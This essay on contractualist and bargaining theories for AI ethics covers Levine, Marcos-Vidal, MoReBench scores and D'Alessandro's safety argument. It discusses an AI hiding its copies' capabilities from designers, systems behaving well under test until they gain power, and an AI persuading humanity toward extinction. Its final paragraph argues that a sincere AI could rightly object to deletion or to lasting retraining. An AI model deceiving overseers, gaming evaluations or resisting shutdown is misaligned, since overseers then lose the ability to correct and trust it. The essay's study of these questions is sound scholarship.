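To test the idea, Levine and colleagues gave language models 240 cases of this kind. Following a common rule gave the right answer in half of them, and in the rest the AI had to break the rule to benefit everyone. Models told to follow rules used little computing but often failed the harder cases, while models told to simulate a bargain got nearly everything right but used the most computing. Models told to choose a method first fell in between, and this instruction seemed to help the smallest model most. Because the researchers decided the right answers by asking what would benefit everyone involved, the near-perfect scores show that models can follow the method but don't establish that it is morally sound.

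The formula also subtracts the AI's costs from other people's benefits. Someone harmed by a shortcut might reasonably object that the AI could have spent a little more computing time on her case. Her objection would become stronger as computing became cheaper, so a very powerful AI would have less excuse for relying on shortcuts.

### Bargaining or impartial deliberation

The product of gains has the same weakness as Gauthier's bargain. In simple cases, both rules split the surplus equally, so a labourer who can produce little alone gets a smaller share of the output than a landowner who can produce a lot alone. Levine and colleagues exclude coercion, but an uncoerced labourer may still have a poor alternative. An AI applying the formula faithfully would give him less because of his weak position.

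In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, a comment on the theory, Gabriel and Franklin, who both also worked on the 2025 paper, recommend a modified version centred on impartial deliberation. People who deliberate impartially look for terms they could defend to the labourer as well as the landowner, and they don't count the landowner's ability to hold out longer as a reason. This brings the theory closer to Scanlon and Rawls but makes it harder to write down as a formula. An AI that simulates a bargain has to estimate what people want and what they would do without a deal, while one that deliberates impartially also has to judge which of their objections deserve weight.

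### Weighing one objection against another

In August 2026, Marcos-Vidal and colleagues published an argumentation framework that starts from Scanlon instead. It turns each person's objection into a formal argument, and stronger arguments defeat weaker ones. In their worked example, a household AI knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette, and it must decide whether to tell another person in the house, perhaps her partner.

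The smoker gives privacy a weight of 3 and autonomy a weight of 2, while her partner gives privacy 1 and autonomy 2. The framework ignores weights below 2, so the partner's concern for privacy doesn't count. It then allows only the person the information is about to object on grounds of privacy, and only the person who would receive it to argue on grounds of autonomy that knowing would help him make better choices. The smoker's weight for autonomy therefore has no effect. Her weight for privacy, 3, is greater than her partner's weight for autonomy, 2, so the AI keeps the secret.

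If the smoker had consented, her objection would disappear and the AI would tell her partner. If his weight for autonomy were 3, each argument would defeat the other and the framework would give no verdict, but if it were 4, his argument would win. He could therefore get his way by overstating how much he values autonomy, and Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that people could manipulate their weights. They expect that designers would usually set the weights or the system would infer them from context.

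Even honestly reported weights fit Scanlon's theory imperfectly. He counts reasons that anyone in a given position would have, whereas these weights record how much a particular person minds. An AI that wanted paperclips above all else could sincerely give its own projects the highest weight. The framework also judges one act at a time, so it would miss burdens that build up over many small acts, such as repeated power cuts.

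### Where the AI stands in the agreement

In the cigarette example, the household AI has no weights of its own. It applies an agreement between two humans and gives up nothing under it. Most of these proposals share this structure. Levine and colleagues expect AI systems to deal with other AI agents as well as people, and they want a personal assistant to obey its user only within limits that others could accept. Those limits would protect people from someone who controlled a powerful AI, but they don't address an AI whose own goals conflict with what humans would agree to.

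Making the AI a party to the bargain wouldn't solve this, because once the AI gains nothing from working with humans, no agreement leaves both sides better off. A designer can avoid this result by leaving the AI's interests out of the calculation. Humans then keep their claims however little they contribute, but the bargain no longer gives the AI a reason to respect the outcome.

Training would have to supply that reason. The proposals describe how an AI should work out what people would accept, but give little detail on how much weight that should carry against the AI's other goals. In Mohseni's model, the weight an independent AI must give to human welfare can keep rising with its capability, so a disposition strong enough for an assistant that opens files might be too weak for a system that could take the land people live on.

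If the AI has interests, leaving them out is also a moral problem. Scanlon's test would then omit one party's objections, and humans would be disregarding the AI's interests as they fear it might disregard theirs.

### What the tests have found

Researchers have begun to test whether language models can reason in the ways these theories require. *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, for which 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, at least 20 per dilemma. A separate set has 30 cases for each of five moral theories, including Scanlon's and Gauthier's. The models receive a short definition of the theory and have to apply it.

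An expert gives each criterion a weight, from +3 for something essential to −3 for a serious error. A response earns points equal to the size of the weight when it includes what a positive criterion calls for or avoids what a negative one penalizes. If the weights are +3, +2 and −3, a response that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the error earns 6 of the 8 available points and scores 75. A language model grades the responses, and in a check, it agreed with human experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

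Chiu and colleagues graded the models' intermediate reasoning as well as their final answers. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Model | Gauthier, reasoning | Scanlon, reasoning | Gauthier, final answer | Scanlon, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 64.9 | 64.5 | 78.3 | 78.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 53.7 | 67.0 | 55.6 | 65.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.8 | 41.3 | 67.3 | 72.6 |
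| Qwen3-235B | 72.2 | 72.0 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| Average of 14 models | 56.7 | 62.6 | 68.8 | 73.1 |

On average, the models did worst on Gauthier's theory in both their reasoning and their final answers. They did best on Kant's, with averages of 65.9 and 77.4. Small differences mean little with only 30 cases per theory. Gemini's low reasoning scores may also be misleading, because developers of closed models tend to release summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text.

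These models were from 2025. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reanalyses the benchmark and attributes part of their poor results to the wording and coverage of the criteria. It finds that current models can identify the moral considerations in a structured dilemma and weigh them sensibly, but leaves open whether they reach their judgements for the right reasons.

The definition of Scanlon's theory given to models rules out adding up benefits and harms across people. This matches his 1998 book but not his recent view that several people's reasons can count together. In the definition of Gauthier's theory, the parties negotiate from positions they reached without disadvantaging others. This builds in the Lockean proviso, so a model can score well without addressing why a far stronger party would accept the proviso.

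Models seldom reason like Gauthier's bargainers unless someone asks them to. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three models showed no contractarian reasoning by default. When researchers told them to use only that theory, the models mostly complied, but they switched between theories in about 43 per cent of their reasoning steps. The paper suggests that contractarianism is rarer in training data and overlaps with other theories. These results aren't very reassuring, because a model that doesn't recommend self-interested bargaining to others might still bargain that way if it had interests of its own.

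### What a good score can show

A low score can reveal a real problem. In one *MoReBench* case, an AI has created versions of itself that could counsel people in crisis. Its designers would be more comfortable using these versions if they seemed like simple chatbots, so the AI considers hiding how capable they are. Gemini 2.5 Flash focused on whether to mislead the designers and overlooked the AI's obligations to the patients. An AI that doesn't notice whom its actions affect can't justify those actions to them, whatever its intentions.

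A high score is much weaker evidence of good intentions, because an AI doesn't have to accept a moral theory to apply it correctly. Suppose 95 per cent of sincere contractualists would pass a test of contractualist reasoning, and so would 95 per cent of capable systems that only wanted humans to trust them. People could not tell from a pass which kind they were dealing with. The test would also give an indifferent AI no reason to become sincere, since Gauthier's argument for honesty works only if people trust honest agents more often than dishonest ones.

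Chiu and colleagues found that reasoning affects what models choose. In 30 cases, they replaced a model's own reasoning with an expert's argument for the opposite action. The models changed their choice between 81 and 92 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with less than 10 per cent when the expert's argument supported their original choice. But the models seem to follow whatever argument they are given, which would be worrying in a powerful agent if someone could give it a clever argument for taking people's land. Changing sides wasn't necessarily a mistake, though, because the experts had written good arguments for both sides of these dilemmas.

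Tests of what models will do for a user come somewhat closer to measuring conduct. In a 2026 comparison reported by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24 per cent of requests that would have violated a deontological principle, whereas Grok 4.2 carried out ethically charged requests that other models refused. But a model that refuses a request in such a test doesn't have to give up resources it wants or accept a limit that nobody could enforce. To learn how an AI would treat people it didn't need, researchers would have to observe it when being fair meant giving up something it wanted and it believed that nobody was watching. Even then, a system that suspected a test could behave well until it had real power.

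### Would a sincere contractualist AI be safe?

D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that an AI might be dangerous even if researchers could establish that it really accepted a moral theory and acted on it. He calls an AI morally aligned if a plausible set of moral rules largely guides its behaviour, and safe if it doesn't unduly harm or endanger humans. An AI that followed its moral theory perfectly could be unsafe if the theory required it to sacrifice people, while an abusive chatbot could be safe if researchers kept it in a laboratory and ignored its insults.

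He applies the argument to contractualism using the ethics of having children. Some philosophers hold that it is wrong to impose serious harm on people without their consent. Every life contains serious harms, and nobody can consent to being born, so having children seems wrong. Remaining childless wrongs nobody, because people who never exist have no claims. An AI that accepted this might try to persuade humanity to stop reproducing. If it cared above all about preventing future violations, it might disempower or even kill people to prevent them.

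This is a serious problem for a theory that requires consent to every harm, but Scanlon's doesn't. Under his theory, having children is permissible if no one could reasonably reject a principle that permits it. People who want families have a strong objection to a ban, while a child with a good life has only a weak objection to the principle that let her be born. People alive now also have an overwhelming objection to being killed or sterilised for the sake of a theory, so an AI that applied Scanlon's test correctly wouldn't do either.

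D'Alessandro replies that much depends on which objections the AI considers reasonable. If it were certain of its principles and believed they ruled out having children, it might dismiss human protests as irrational. He also cites a contractualist analysis by Finneron-Burns, who finds no obvious moral objection to voluntary extinction. On that view, a highly persuasive AI could think it was doing nothing wrong by talking people into extinction. Scanlon requires agreement to be informed and unforced, which excludes obvious manipulation, but D'Alessandro doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between manipulation and superhumanly skilful persuasion.

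Humans would also have trouble knowing that the AI was applying the right theory correctly. They would have to be confident in the theory, the training that instilled it, the AI's ability to apply it, and its ability to approximate the answer when it can't apply the theory directly. If they were 90 per cent sure of each, and the four were independent, they could be only about 66 per cent sure of all four together.

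Partly for this reason, D'Alessandro thinks safety should take priority over morality when the two conflict and the possible harm is catastrophic. People can usually reverse a safety measure but not extinction. He doesn't think developers can solve the problem just by adding absolute prohibitions to a moral theory. An AI forbidden to take any risk of serious harm couldn't act at all. An AI forbidden to exceed a fixed level of risk would have no basis for choosing between two options above that level, even if one would kill a thousand people and the other everyone.

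If a sincere contractualist AI had interests, it might also have an objection to a principle that let its developers shut it down or retrain it whenever they liked. But humans who couldn't tell a sincere AI from a dangerous one would have a powerful objection to any principle that left them unable to stop either. A temporary pause would delay the sincere AI, while people could lose everything if they mistook a dangerous AI for a sincere one. An AI that cared about justifying itself to humans would have to consider how little they could verify, so it would have reason to accept a pause even if it knew it was trustworthy. It would have a much stronger objection to permanent deletion, or to restrictions that humans kept in place after they had found a reliable way to check.
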